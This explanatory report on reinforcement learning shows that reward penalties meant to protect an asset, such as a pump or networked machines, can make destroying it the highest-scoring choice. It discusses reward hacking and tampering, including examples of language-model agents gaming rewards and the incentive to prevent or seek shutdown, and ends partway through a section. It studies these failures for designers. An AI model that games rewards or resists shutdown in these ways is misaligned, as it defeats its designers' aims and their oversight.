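# Reward terms that protect an asset can teach agents to destroy it

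## Background: rewards, penalties and the example of the pump

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. A designer writes the scoring rule, and the agent tries out actions and shifts towards those that bring a higher total. Often the designer also wants the agent to look after something while it works, such as a machine it operates or a vase in a robot's way. The usual method is to add a penalty, which subtracts from the score when the thing is damaged or put at risk. These penalties often help, but if a penalty applies only while the thing exists, an agent that can get rid of the thing can stop the penalty by doing so, and may score higher than an agent that took good care of it.

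### How reinforcement learning works

An agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it receives a description of the current state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state, which can depend partly on chance. For an agent that maintains machinery, the state might be the age, temperature and condition of each machine, and the actions might be to repair a machine or leave it alone. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another together define a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

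The agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Training changes the policy. Some algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state and favour actions that lead to states with high estimates. Others adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely after it has led to a high total reward. With either kind of algorithm, in the basic set-up, what the designer wants affects the policy only if it affects the reward.

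The total that the agent maximises is the return. If R1 is the reward for the first step, R2 the reward for the second and so on, the return is

R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + γ³R4 + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, the eleventh reward counts for about 60% of its undiscounted value and the fifty-first for about 8%.

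If an agent receives the same reward at every step forever, the discounted total is that reward times S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Everything after the first term is γ times the same series, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The total is 20 times the per-step reward at γ = 0.95 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. The choice of γ therefore determines how a small penalty repeated forever compares with a large one-time penalty.

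Some tasks have a natural end, like a game or a trip through a maze. One run of such a task is an episode, and the state in which it finishes is the terminal state. By convention, the agent is treated as staying in that state forever and receiving zero reward. An agent whose other rewards are negative can therefore get a higher total by ending the episode sooner. Designers use this deliberately when they take away one point for every step an agent spends in a maze, so that it learns to leave quickly.

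The same arithmetic can work against the designer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from the AI company DeepMind, describes this problem for agents that people may need to switch off. If shutdown brings a return of zero, an agent whose expected return is otherwise positive scores better by preventing the shutdown, and one whose expected return is negative scores better by switching itself off. Only an agent whose expected return is exactly zero has nothing to gain from either.

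A continuing task is a task without a terminal state. Running a plant is a typical example, since the work goes on even after a machine is gone.

### Why designers add penalties

A task reward usually measures one thing. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to move a box from one place to another, with a vase on the direct route. If the reward is based only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, and going round it takes longer. The robot can therefore break the vase even when it is working properly.

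In Leike and colleagues' own test environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box where it cannot move it back. On a slightly longer route, it leaves the box where it can still return it. The designers also want to penalize the agent by 5 points if the box ends up stuck against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues deliberately left this penalty out of the reward and put it into a second score, the performance function, which the agent never sees. The gap between the two scores measures how far the reward falls short of what the designers want. They trained two standard learning algorithms of the time on their environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward fairly well but did poorly on the hidden score wherever the two scores differed. Leike and colleagues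 acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because neither algorithm had any way to detect what the reward left out.

The obvious repair is to move the missing part into the reward:

reward = task reward − λ × (measure of harm)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily harm to the asset counts against reward from the task. Designers have other tools, such as extra rewards that guide learning (reward shaping) and budgets that cap the total harm, but a weighted penalty is the simplest to write.

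*Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Park and Kim, 2026) tests such a term in a simulated hydropower plant that stores electricity by pumping water uphill. The pump has to draw a contracted average amount of power over every five-minute block, and the corrections this requires wear it out. Wear is scored with an index that combines swings in power, movement of the vanes that control the flow, and losses from running the pump at less efficient speeds. Higher scores mean more wear. Under normal demand, a conventional fixed-speed controller scored 0.0134, a learning agent rewarded only for power delivery scored 0.0157, and an agent with the wear index in its reward scored 0.0036.

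The agent with the wear penalty delivered power less accurately, with an average error of 0.300 megawatts, compared with 0.218 for the agent without it. The penalty also doesn't explain all of the improvement in how the pump was treated, because Kwon and colleagues gave the agent with the penalty a bonus for efficiency, looser tolerances on power delivery and a wider range of speeds. Still, as an engineer would hope, that agent treated the pump much better than the old controller did, while the agent without the penalty treated it a little worse.

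In that simulation the agent controls the pump's speed, and in one version it can also make small adjustments to the vanes. It cannot take the pump out of service, so there is a pump to score at every step. The maintenance system in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Condition-Based Maintenance of Multi-Pump Equipment* (Yasuno, 2026) is similar. It covers three industrial pumps, the oldest 19.7 years old, and the agent can do nothing to each pump, repair it or replace it. The reward includes +20 for every pump in normal condition and −10 for every pump in an anomalous one, along with maintenance costs and some smaller terms. Replacement puts a new pump where the old one stood, so there are always three pumps to score. Neither design has to define a reward for a missing pump, because neither lets the agent remove a pump without replacing it.

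In this report, the asset is the object, system or being that the designer wants kept in good condition. A condition penalty is a reward term that lowers the agent's reward according to the asset's state, such as its damage, risk or exposure. Removal is any act after which the penalty calculation no longer includes the asset, and destroying the asset is the clearest example.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. On average it scored 20% more than human players, without finishing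 the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent earned the reward by flipping the block over.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that exact specification matters more as learning algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weak one misses. There is also a theoretical reason to expect loopholes. Two reward functions are unhackable if raising the return on one can never lower the return on the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 theory paper, proves that across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. Useful unhackable pairs do exist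 for restricted sets of policies, so a designer who knows which policies the agent can reach is in a better position than one who has to guard against all of them.

The problem also occurs in language models, whose developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the DeepMind environments as text. In one of them, a miniature boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly, much as the CoastRunners agent had circled its lagoon. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened.

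How often current systems behave this way varies widely between systems. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the safety firm Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios in December 2026 and found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates apply only to that test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, advises against pooling rates from different tests because tasks, prompts and the agent's access to the scoring code all differ.

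An agent that gets rid of an asset to stop the penalty on it is reward hacking by this definition. This can happen without a bug in the scoring code or a faulty sensor, even if the penalty measures the asset's condition perfectly while the asset exists.

### The pump example

An agent is responsible for an old pump. The task is a continuing one, with γ = 0.95. The designer wants the pump kept in good order and has added a condition penalty to the reward for that purpose. The agent can neglect the pump, guard it or scrap it:

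| Choice | Real cost | Condition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect the pump | none | 0.5 at every step |
| Guard the pump | 0.1 at every step, for effort | 0.2 at every step |
| Scrap the pump | 2, once | none |

The reward at each step is minus the sum of the charges that apply at that step. Guarding does not reduce the penalty to zero, because an old pump carries some risk however well the agent maintains it.

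The two columns list different kinds of charges. Effort and scrapping use up labour and money under any reward function. The designer added the condition penalty to influence the policy. No one actually pays it, and the designer can change it at will.

The penalty is well designed for getting the agent to guard the pump rather than neglect it. Without the penalty, guarding would lower the agent's reward by 0.1 per step and neglect would not lower it at all, so the agent would learn to leave the pump alone. With the penalty, the agent loses 0.1 by guarding but avoids a penalty of 0.3. A designer who tested the agent only on those two choices would see it guard the pump and would reasonably be satisfied.

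The designer calculates all penalties from the state at the end of each step. If the agent makes the third choice and scraps the pump during the first step, the pump is gone by the end of that step. The agent therefore loses 2 for scrapping it but gets no condition penalty for that step or any later one. A penalty formula's missing-asset value is the number it returns once the asset is gone. Here that value is zero, possibly without the designer ever having decided on it, because the formula takes the pump's condition as its input and a scrapped pump has no condition.

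The example is simplified. A real neglected pump would get worse and the charge would grow over time, but here the charge stays at 0.5, so the total can be found with a single multiplication by 20. The pump never breaks down by itself and can't be replaced. The reward also leaves out the water the pump delivers. If the agent earned reward for the water, it would lose that reward by scrapping the pump, which might be enough to make it keep the pump. Without that reward, the agent's choice depends on how a single charge of 2 for scrapping the pump compares with smaller charges that recur at every step.

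## When destroying an asset scores better than protecting it

Multiplying every recurring penalty by 20 makes guarding the pump score better than neglecting it (−6 versus −10), but it also makes scrapping the pump score better than either. Scrapping gives a return of −2 because the agent is penalized once and not again.

### The condition for removal to pay

The same comparison works for any asset. Let c be the lowest charge per step that the agent can reach while it keeps the asset, counting the effort of protection as well as whatever penalty remains. Let m be the missing-asset value, written as a charge per step, and let K be the one-time cost of removal. An agent that removes the asset in the first step pays K once and m at every step. An agent that keeps it pays c at every step. Removal gives the higher return when

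K + m/(1 − γ) < c/(1 − γ)

which is the same as

K < (c − m)/(1 − γ)

For the pump, c is 0.3, m is 0 and K is 2. The right-hand side is 6, so the inequality holds by a wide margin.

The failure occurs when a reward penalizes the agent based on an asset's condition, the designer wants the asset to survive, and this inequality holds. It can hold only if m is smaller than c, so that a missing asset scores better than the best protection the agent can provide. This condition is easy to meet. Even an agent that reduced the pump's penalty to zero would still lose 0.1 per step for effort, and its return of −2 would only tie with scrapping. The value assigned to a missing asset matters just as much. If the formula subtracted 0.2 per step for a missing pump, scrapping would total −6 and tie with ordinary guarding. How natural zero seems as the value for a missing asset depends on whether the penalty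 measures damage, risk or exposure.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives a version that is easier to think about:

(1 − γ)K < c − m

The left side is what the agent saves by delaying removal by one step. Delaying a cost of 2 at γ = 0.95 saves 0.1. The right side is the extra charge for keeping the asset during that step, here 0.3. The charge exceeds the saving at every step, so the agent does best to scrap the pump immediately.

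### A longer horizon and a heavier penalty

Guarding the pump scores higher than scrapping it when 0.3/(1 − γ) is less than 2, or when γ is below 0.85. Above that value, scrapping scores higher because the discounted future penalties add up to more than the one-time penalty for scrapping.

| γ | Neglect | Guard | Scrap | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2 | guard |
| 0.85 | −3.3 | −2 | −2 | guard and scrap tie |
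| 0.95 | −10 | −6 | −2 | scrap |
| 0.99 | −50 | −30 | −2 | scrap |

The designer has good reason to want a high γ. Maintenance takes effort now and its benefits come later, so an agent that heavily discounts the future will tend to skip it. But a high γ also makes permanently escaping the penalty more attractive.

Short trials can also hide the problem. At γ = 0.95, guarding the pump reduces the discounted return by 1.81 over seven steps and by 2.02 over eight. An agent trained only on seven-step runs would learn to guard the pump even if it could scrap it, while one trained on much longer runs would have reason to scrap it.

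A designer who finds an agent neglecting an asset will probably try a heavier penalty. Suppose the designer multiplies both of the pump's penalties by λ. Write n for the original penalty under neglect, r for the penalty that remains under guarding and e for the effort of guarding. With a missing-asset value of zero, guarding is the best of the three choices only if

e/(n − r) < λ < ((1 − γ)K − e)/r

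Below the lower limit, the penalty is too small to justify the effort of guarding, so neglect scores better. Above the upper limit, the penalty that guarding cannot prevent is large enough that scrapping scores better. For the pump, the lower limit is 1/3. The upper limit is 1.5 at γ = 0.80, so doubling the original penalty at that discount factor would make the agent switch from guarding the pump to scrapping it.

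The range of λ that makes guarding the best choice narrows as γ rises, and above about 0.917 it is empty. At γ = 0.95, the agent does best to neglect the pump if λ is below 0.2 and to scrap it if λ is above that. A designer who raised λ would see the agent switch from ignoring the pump to destroying it, without ever guarding it.

### What the argument assumes

The calculation depends on four premises, and any of them can be false in a given system.

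The agent has to be able to remove the asset. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The inequality covers only the second condition. The agents in Kwon and colleagues' hydropower plant and Yasuno's pump room don't meet the first, because they can't remove the assets they protect. A software agent with permission to delete the files it looks after does meet it.

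Removing the "scrap" action may not be enough, however, because many assets fail when no one looks after them. Suppose that a neglected pump breaks down permanently after a certain number of steps and that the penalty then stops. If it breaks down after 17 steps, neglect totals −5.8, slightly better than −6 for guarding. If it lasts 18 steps or more, guarding scores better.

A learning agent also has to discover the removal strategy, which an ideal planner would find without trial and error. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a closely related result that formalizes the incentive Leike and colleagues described for shutdown. If all its rewards are negative, an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment and chooses actions perfectly will take an action that brings certain death. Death has an implicit value of zero, which doesn't change when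 the designer shifts the other rewards up or down. Giving a missing asset a value of zero has the same effect in the pump example, except that the asset disappears and the agent continues.

Real learning algorithms are less thorough, but they do find exits of this kind. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) studies a controller balancing a simulated pendulum, where the run ends if the pendulum strays too far. When the controller minimized costs, the early ending created a false optimum in which it drove the pendulum straight to the boundary, where costs stopped accumulating. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes the mechanism in algorithms that learn to estimate future reward. If every ordinary reward is negative and an ending counts as zero, the agent keeps returning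 to endings it has already reached, even when they mean failing the task.

Something similar would happen with the pump. The estimate for the state without a pump stays at zero while the estimates for the states with a pump fall, so a few accidental scrappings could be enough for the agent to learn to scrap it. Both pieces of evidence concern the end of an episode, though, not the loss of an asset in a task that continues. The false optimum in the pendulum problem was also only local, so a search may not get stuck in it.

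For destroying the pump to score better than protecting it, the removal penalty K must also be less than 6 at γ = 0.95, or less than 30 at γ = 0.99. K includes only costs that appear in the reward. If the reward includes the labour of scrapping the old pump but not the price of a replacement, K is 2, even if the replacement costs the owner far more than the labour.

The last premise, that nothing else in the reward makes the asset worth keeping, is false in many systems. If the agent earned more than 0.2 per step for the water the pump delivers, guarding the pump would beat scrapping it at γ = 0.95. More generally, a result in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that, for most reward functions, an optimal policy tends to avoid breaking a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options.

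That result gives little reason to expect an agent to keep the pump. It applies to most of the possible ways of assigning rewards to states, and a condition penalty is far from typical. The penalty lowers the reward in every state that contains the pump and leaves it unchanged in the state without one, so all the extra options that come with keeping the pump are penalized.

### Leaving the asset's value out of the reward

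When the last premise holds, the designer has left the value of having a pump out of the reward. Omissions are not always harmful. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the 2022 paper by Skalse, Howe and colleagues that proved the result about unhackable rewards, gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it can never raise its reward by doing something the owner likes less. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it can, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

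Skalse and colleagues draw an informal rule from the example, which is that a reward can safely omit details if together they don't outweigh any single detail it includes. The pump reward breaks this rule because it includes the difference between a guarded pump and a neglected one but omits the difference between having a pump and having none, which matters more to the designer.

The pump reward is also hackable by their formal definition, because it ranks some policies in the opposite order from the designer. The designer ranks guarding first, neglect second and scrapping last, while the agent's reward ranks scrapping first, guarding second and neglect last. The two rankings agree on the order of guarding and neglect, and conflict only when scrapping is included.

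Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite set of policies there is a useful unhackable reward that doesn't simply copy the designer's ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions using visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If each policy's visit counts are the coordinates of a point, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so the theorem doesn't apply when the only policies are guarding and neglect. In that case, any reward that distinguishes them either copies the designer's ranking or reverses it.

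The three pump policies meet the corrected condition, and an unhackable reward for them is easy to find. One example is a penalty of 1 for every step without a pump, with no other terms. Guarding and neglecting the pump then tie, scrapping it comes last, and no pair of policies is in the wrong order. But the condition penalty was meant to make the agent maintain the pump, and this reward gives it no reason to. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable simplification exists, but that simplification may leave out what the designer needed.

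Hackability is a strict standard, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that a designer can't tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic.

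*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. It requires a reference policy under which the agent's reward correlates with the true reward. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best for the agent's reward does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The pump example meets this definition too. Suppose the reference policy is a crew's routine of guarding the pump on most days and neglecting it on others. The penalty tracks the crew's performance well, but the policy that maximizes the agent's reward is to scrap the pump, which is worse than anything the crew does. The correlation doesn't reveal this problem because the crew never scraps a pump, so there is no data on missing pumps.

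### Tampering, inaction and wanted removal

Scrapping the pump needs a different remedy from cheating the sensor, though the two can look alike. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can change the reward function itself, for example by rewriting its code, or corrupt the information the function receives. A cleaning robot does the second if it closes its cameras so that it sees no mess. The mess is still there, and a reward based on accurate information would still penalize it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells this example from a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues.

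Accurate information does not protect the pump, because the formula returns zero when given a true report that the pump is gone. Everitt and colleagues explicitly distinguish tampering from this kind of situation, in which a reward function gives an unintended high reward in certain states and an agent can collect it just by going to those states. One remedy they examine for corrupted information is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, but this would not help here, because the agent would correctly believe that it had scrapped the pump. By contrast, an agent that marked a running pump as "decommissioned" in the plant's database would be tampering, and a better sensor could catch it.

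The boundary is not perfectly sharp because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a reward function can in principle penalize tampering like any other behaviour if the state includes the effects of tampering. The useful question for a designer is whether correct information would restore the penalty.

Inaction is also a separate problem from destroying the asset. An agent may do nothing because protection takes effort, or because every action it could take risks a penalty. The asset stays in place and any penalty continues. A heavier penalty for neglect can get an agent that is only saving effort to protect the asset, but it strengthens the incentive to remove the asset. The exception is the fragile pump, which breaks down when neglected, so an agent can remove it by doing nothing.

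Sometimes the designer wants the asset gone. For example, a plant may have an old tank of toxic solvent that it no longer uses. A risk penalty on the tank falls to zero once the agent has safely emptied and dismantled it, as it should, because nothing can leak any more. The inequality holds for the tank as well as the pump, but the tank's penalty represents harm that people nearby might suffer, and removing the tank removes that harm. The pump's penalty was meant to get the agent to take care of something the designer wanted to keep.

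Many assets are both useful and dangerous. A dam, for example, supplies water but could burst. Whether to demolish it depends on how much the water is worth compared with the risk, but a reward that includes only the risk leaves out the water's value. If demolition is cheap enough, the agent will demolish the dam however valuable the water is.

### Smart's objection to Popper

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about a theory with the same structure. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) named the view and raised what became the standard objection.

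Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is the only aim, the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought using it would obviously be wicked, and concluded that the principle was wrong.

Smart noted that even a somewhat painful killing might count as justified, because the toothache and illness ahead of a person usually outweigh a brief stab of pain. This is another form of the pump inequality, in which a single harm is weighed against a lifetime of smaller ones and the life itself is given no value. Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism does better in such cases because it also counts the happiness the victims would have had.

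Smart admitted that the example doesn't quite work against Popper himself, who held two further principles, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny". A ruler who killed everyone would presumably violate both. Smart answered that these principles rest on consequences: tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, and if the weapon kills everyone, no one is left to be miserable. If the principles are instead independent, they conflict with minimizing suffering, and Smart thought that anyone who took that aim seriously would put it first. This last step is the weakest, since someone who holds several principles can rank the ban on tyranny above the reduction of suffering.

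*From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) reviews the main replies. Harry Acton and John Watkins objected that reducing suffering is different from eliminating it. R. N. Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, responded that this is like denying that zero is a number. His response seems right if the theory's goal is the smallest possible total of suffering. A defender could avoid it only by saying that the goal is to improve lives while they last, which is a different theory.

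Other replies are practical. David Pearce argues that no one could plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life without causing great distress. Clark Wolf similarly argues that a policy of killing the most miserable would spread fear and make people even more miserable. Watkins added that life might evolve again and suffer again. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to attempt such a plan, but as Tabatabaei argues, they don't change what the principle implies. Smart stipulates that his weapon is instant and painless, and even a few million years without suffering would count as an improvement.

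Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, asks whether rival theories do any better. The philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had already made a version of the objection in Swedish in 1955, against his own view, but most people who have used it since favour some other theory that judges acts by their results. Knutsson points out that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, has a parallel problem. It implies that it would be right to painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly higher. Negative utilitarianism would forbid this if the new population also suffered more in total.

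Knutsson finds killing for the sake of extra happiness harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which at least resembles putting an injured animal out of its misery. Readers may disagree about that comparison. Even if Knutsson is right, it follows only that traditional utilitarians cannot use Smart's objection to claim an advantage. That doesn't make the ruler's act acceptable or defend either theory against views that forbid killing for other reasons.

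The deeper disagreement is about whether anything of value is lost when a happy life ends. Knutsson holds that there is no positive well-being, only the absence of problems, so an empty world lacks nothing that would have been good for anyone. On that view, giving an empty world a value of zero is a considered judgment. The pump's designer made no such judgment and may never have thought about what value a missing asset should get.

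Some philosophers have tried to keep the focus on suffering but change the rest of the theory. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases value on needs instead of pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Tabatabaei recommends adding a right to life, which would forbid the ruler's weapon however much suffering it prevented. The theory would then no longer judge actions by suffering alone.

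## How damage, risk and exposure are scored once the asset is gone

A damage penalty should not be zero for a missing pump, because a destroyed pump has suffered all the damage it can. Risk and exposure penalties are harder to fix because zero is the correct value once the pump is gone, yet the agent still gains by destroying it.

### Three measures of one pump

Suppose a pump beside a river is worth 10 when undamaged. Each step brings a 5% chance of a flood, which would ruin every part of the pump it reached. The motor accounts for 6 of the 10, and the agent can keep it dry by maintaining a wall of sandbags.

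Damage is the loss that the pump has already suffered:

damage = value when sound − value now

Exposure is the value that harm could still reach:

exposure = value now − value of the protected parts

Risk is the expected loss, here over a single step:

risk = chance of harm × loss if harm comes

A flood would destroy everything exposed, so in this example the risk is 5% of the exposure.

| State of the pump | Damage | Exposure | Risk per step |
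|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no sandbags | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Sound, motor behind sandbags | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Worn to a value of 6, no sandbags | 4 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Destroyed | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first two risk figures are the penalties for neglecting and guarding the pump in the earlier example, so the penalty in that example behaves exactly like a risk penalty. The example leaves out the floods themselves.

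When the asset is destroyed, damage rises to its maximum, and risk and exposure fall to zero. The zeros are accurate because risk and exposure measure what the owner could still lose. A flood can't ruin a pump that has already been scrapped, so an engineer who reported a risk of 0.5 for it would be wrong.

Risk and exposure fall gradually as a pump loses value. The worn pump carries less risk than a sound one in the same place because a flood would destroy less value. An agent penalized for risk or exposure can therefore gain by letting the pump decay, and improving the pump increases the penalty. Upgrading the unprotected pump to a value of 15, for example, would raise its exposure to 15.

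A damage penalty goes wrong only if the designer implements it badly. The formula uses the pump's undamaged value, so the program has to keep that number after the pump is gone. If the program only sums the damage to items in the current inventory, a scrapped pump has no entry and adds nothing to the penalty.

The agent's incentive to destroy the asset also depends on whether the designer penalizes the level of damage or each new loss. Suppose the pump loses 1 to wear at every step and a crew repairs it each time. If the designer penalizes each new loss, the agent's penalty is 1 per step, or 20 in total at γ = 0.95. If the agent destroys the pump immediately, it receives a single penalty of 10, because nothing is left to wear out. If the designer instead penalizes the current level of damage at every step, a destroyed pump incurs a penalty of 10 per step, or 200 in total, which is more than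 any other state of the pump.

Risk also depends on timing. At the start of each step, the designer could calculate the chance of losing the pump during that step given the agent's chosen action, instead of scoring the pump at the end. Scrapping would then have a loss probability of 1 and a risk penalty of 10. Labour would bring the total penalty to 12, so guarding, at 6, would be better. But the risk penalty applies only once, and at γ = 0.99 the total for guarding rises to 30, which makes scrapping better again.

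### Ten pumps

A plant usually has several pumps, and the designer has to combine their wear scores into one number. Suppose nine pumps score 1 and the tenth scores 11, and any score above 5 counts as failing.

| Penalty based on | All ten pumps | Worst pump deleted | One good pump deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 9 | 19 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Share failing | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| Maximum | 11 | 1 | 11 |

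All four penalties fall when the agent deletes the worst pump, but they differ in how many more pumps the agent has reason to delete. A penalty based on a total falls with every deletion, because even a good pump has some wear, so the agent does best by deleting all the pumps.

With an average, the agent loses by deleting a pump that is better than average but gains by deleting one that is worse. Unless all the scores are equal, some pump is always worse than average. If the ten scores all differed, the agent could keep deleting the worst pump until only the best was left. The same is true of a maximum, since each deletion makes the next-worst pump's score the new maximum. With a share of failing pumps, the agent has no reason to continue once those pumps are gone.

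If the agent deletes all ten pumps, the total is zero. The average and the share become zero divided by zero, and an empty list has no maximum. A programmer has to decide what the code returns in those cases. Zero is a tempting choice because it stops the program from crashing, but it also gives the agent the best possible score.

A fixed denominator helps only if the numerator is right too. In a plant with ten pumps, one of them failing, dividing the number of sound pumps by the original ten gives 0.9 both before and after the agent deletes the failing pump. Subtracting the failing share from 1 also gives 0.9 at first, but 1 after the deletion. The two formulas agree while all ten pumps exist, so a test on a complete plant would not reveal the difference.

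### "Every pump is sound" when there are no pumps

A designer could drop the scores and reward the agent at each step only if every pump is sound. In logic, that condition is false only if there is an unsound pump, so it is true in a plant with no pumps. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, for example, the `all()` function, which tests whether every item in a list is true, returns `True` for an empty list.

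The rule "every pump is sound" can stay true after the agent scraps a pump, but "ten pumps exist and are sound" becomes false. When nobody can remove a pump, the two rules always agree, and the shorter one is easier to write.

Engineers have tools for this problem in formal verification, where they prove mathematically that a design obeys a rule in every possible run. A typical rule for a computer chip is that every request eventually gets an answer. A chip that never sends a request also obeys this rule, but it probably has a design mistake. To detect this, a tool replaces the answer in the rule with an impossible event and tests the chip again. If the chip still passes, the answers did not affect the original result. The tool can also search for a witness, a run in which a request occurs and gets its answer.

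For the plant, the impossible version would be "every pump is both sound and unsound", which is true only if there are no pumps. This check catches an agent that has scrapped all ten pumps but misses an agent that has scrapped nine, because a single surviving pump makes the impossible version false. If the rule covers a whole run ("at every step, every pump is sound"), the check also misses an agent that scraps all ten at the second step, because the pumps present at the first step are enough to pass it. To catch both cases, the designer would have to repeat the check at every step and count the pumps, so it is simpler to write the number ten into the rule.

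### Compromised machines in a network

Researchers train agents to defend computer networks, and their rewards usually count the machines that an attacker controls. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe one of the standard tests, CAGE Challenge 2. The defender protects a simulated factory network with three sections. The attacker starts with control of one user's computer and tries to reach the operational server, on which the factory depends. At every step the defender loses

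- 0.1 for each ordinary computer under the attacker's full control, apart from the one it started with
- 1 for each server under its full control
- 1 if the defender restores a machine to a clean state
- 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

The best possible score is zero. Each restore subtracts 1 from the score to represent lost service. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), who use the same reward in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, explain that a restore interrupts the machine's service for one step. With a penalty of 1, restoring an ordinary computer improves the total score if the computer would otherwise have stayed compromised for more than ten steps.

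The formula doesn't penalize any other outage the defender causes. Suppose the defender could also shut machines down permanently, and the simulator left them out of its counts. Shutting down a compromised server would avoid a penalty of 1 per step without adding any other, although the server would be out of service for the rest of the game. Shutting down the operational server would rule out the penalty of 10. Even healthy machines would be worth shutting down, because the attacker might take them over later. An agent that switched off the whole network at the start would stop the factory and still score close to zero.

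No agent in CAGE Challenge 2 could destroy the asset it was protecting. The defender has 145 possible actions, which include investigating machines, setting up decoys, removing an intruder and restoring a machine, but it can't isolate a machine or shut one down. Each game lasts a fixed 30, 50 or 100 steps, so the defender can't end it early either.

Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added an action that isolates a machine, which simulates unplugging it from the network. Attacks on an isolated machine fail, but an intruder already on it keeps its access and can resume the attack once the defender reconnects the machine. This makes sense for scoring as well as for realism, because the defender can't remove a compromised machine from the count by unplugging it.

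The defender can still isolate a healthy machine to keep it from being counted later. Tholl and colleagues deduct 0.2 points for isolating a user's computer, 0.4 for a machine in the middle section of the network and 0.5 for one in the operational section. They don't specify whether the penalty applies once or at every step. Over a 100-step game, keeping the operational server isolated would lose the defender 0.5 points in the first case and 50 in the second. In the original challenge, the best entry lost about 11 points in 100 steps against the attacker that heads straight for that server. The comparison is rough, because Tholl and colleagues also removed the decoys, but it suggests that isolating the server would lose far fewer points than defending it if the penalty applies once, and far more if it applies at every step. Their agents learned about equally well with and without the new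 actions, but they don't report how often the agents isolated anything.

A different reward appears in Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. At each step the defender earns the share of machines that the attacker has not compromised:

reward = (N − C)/N

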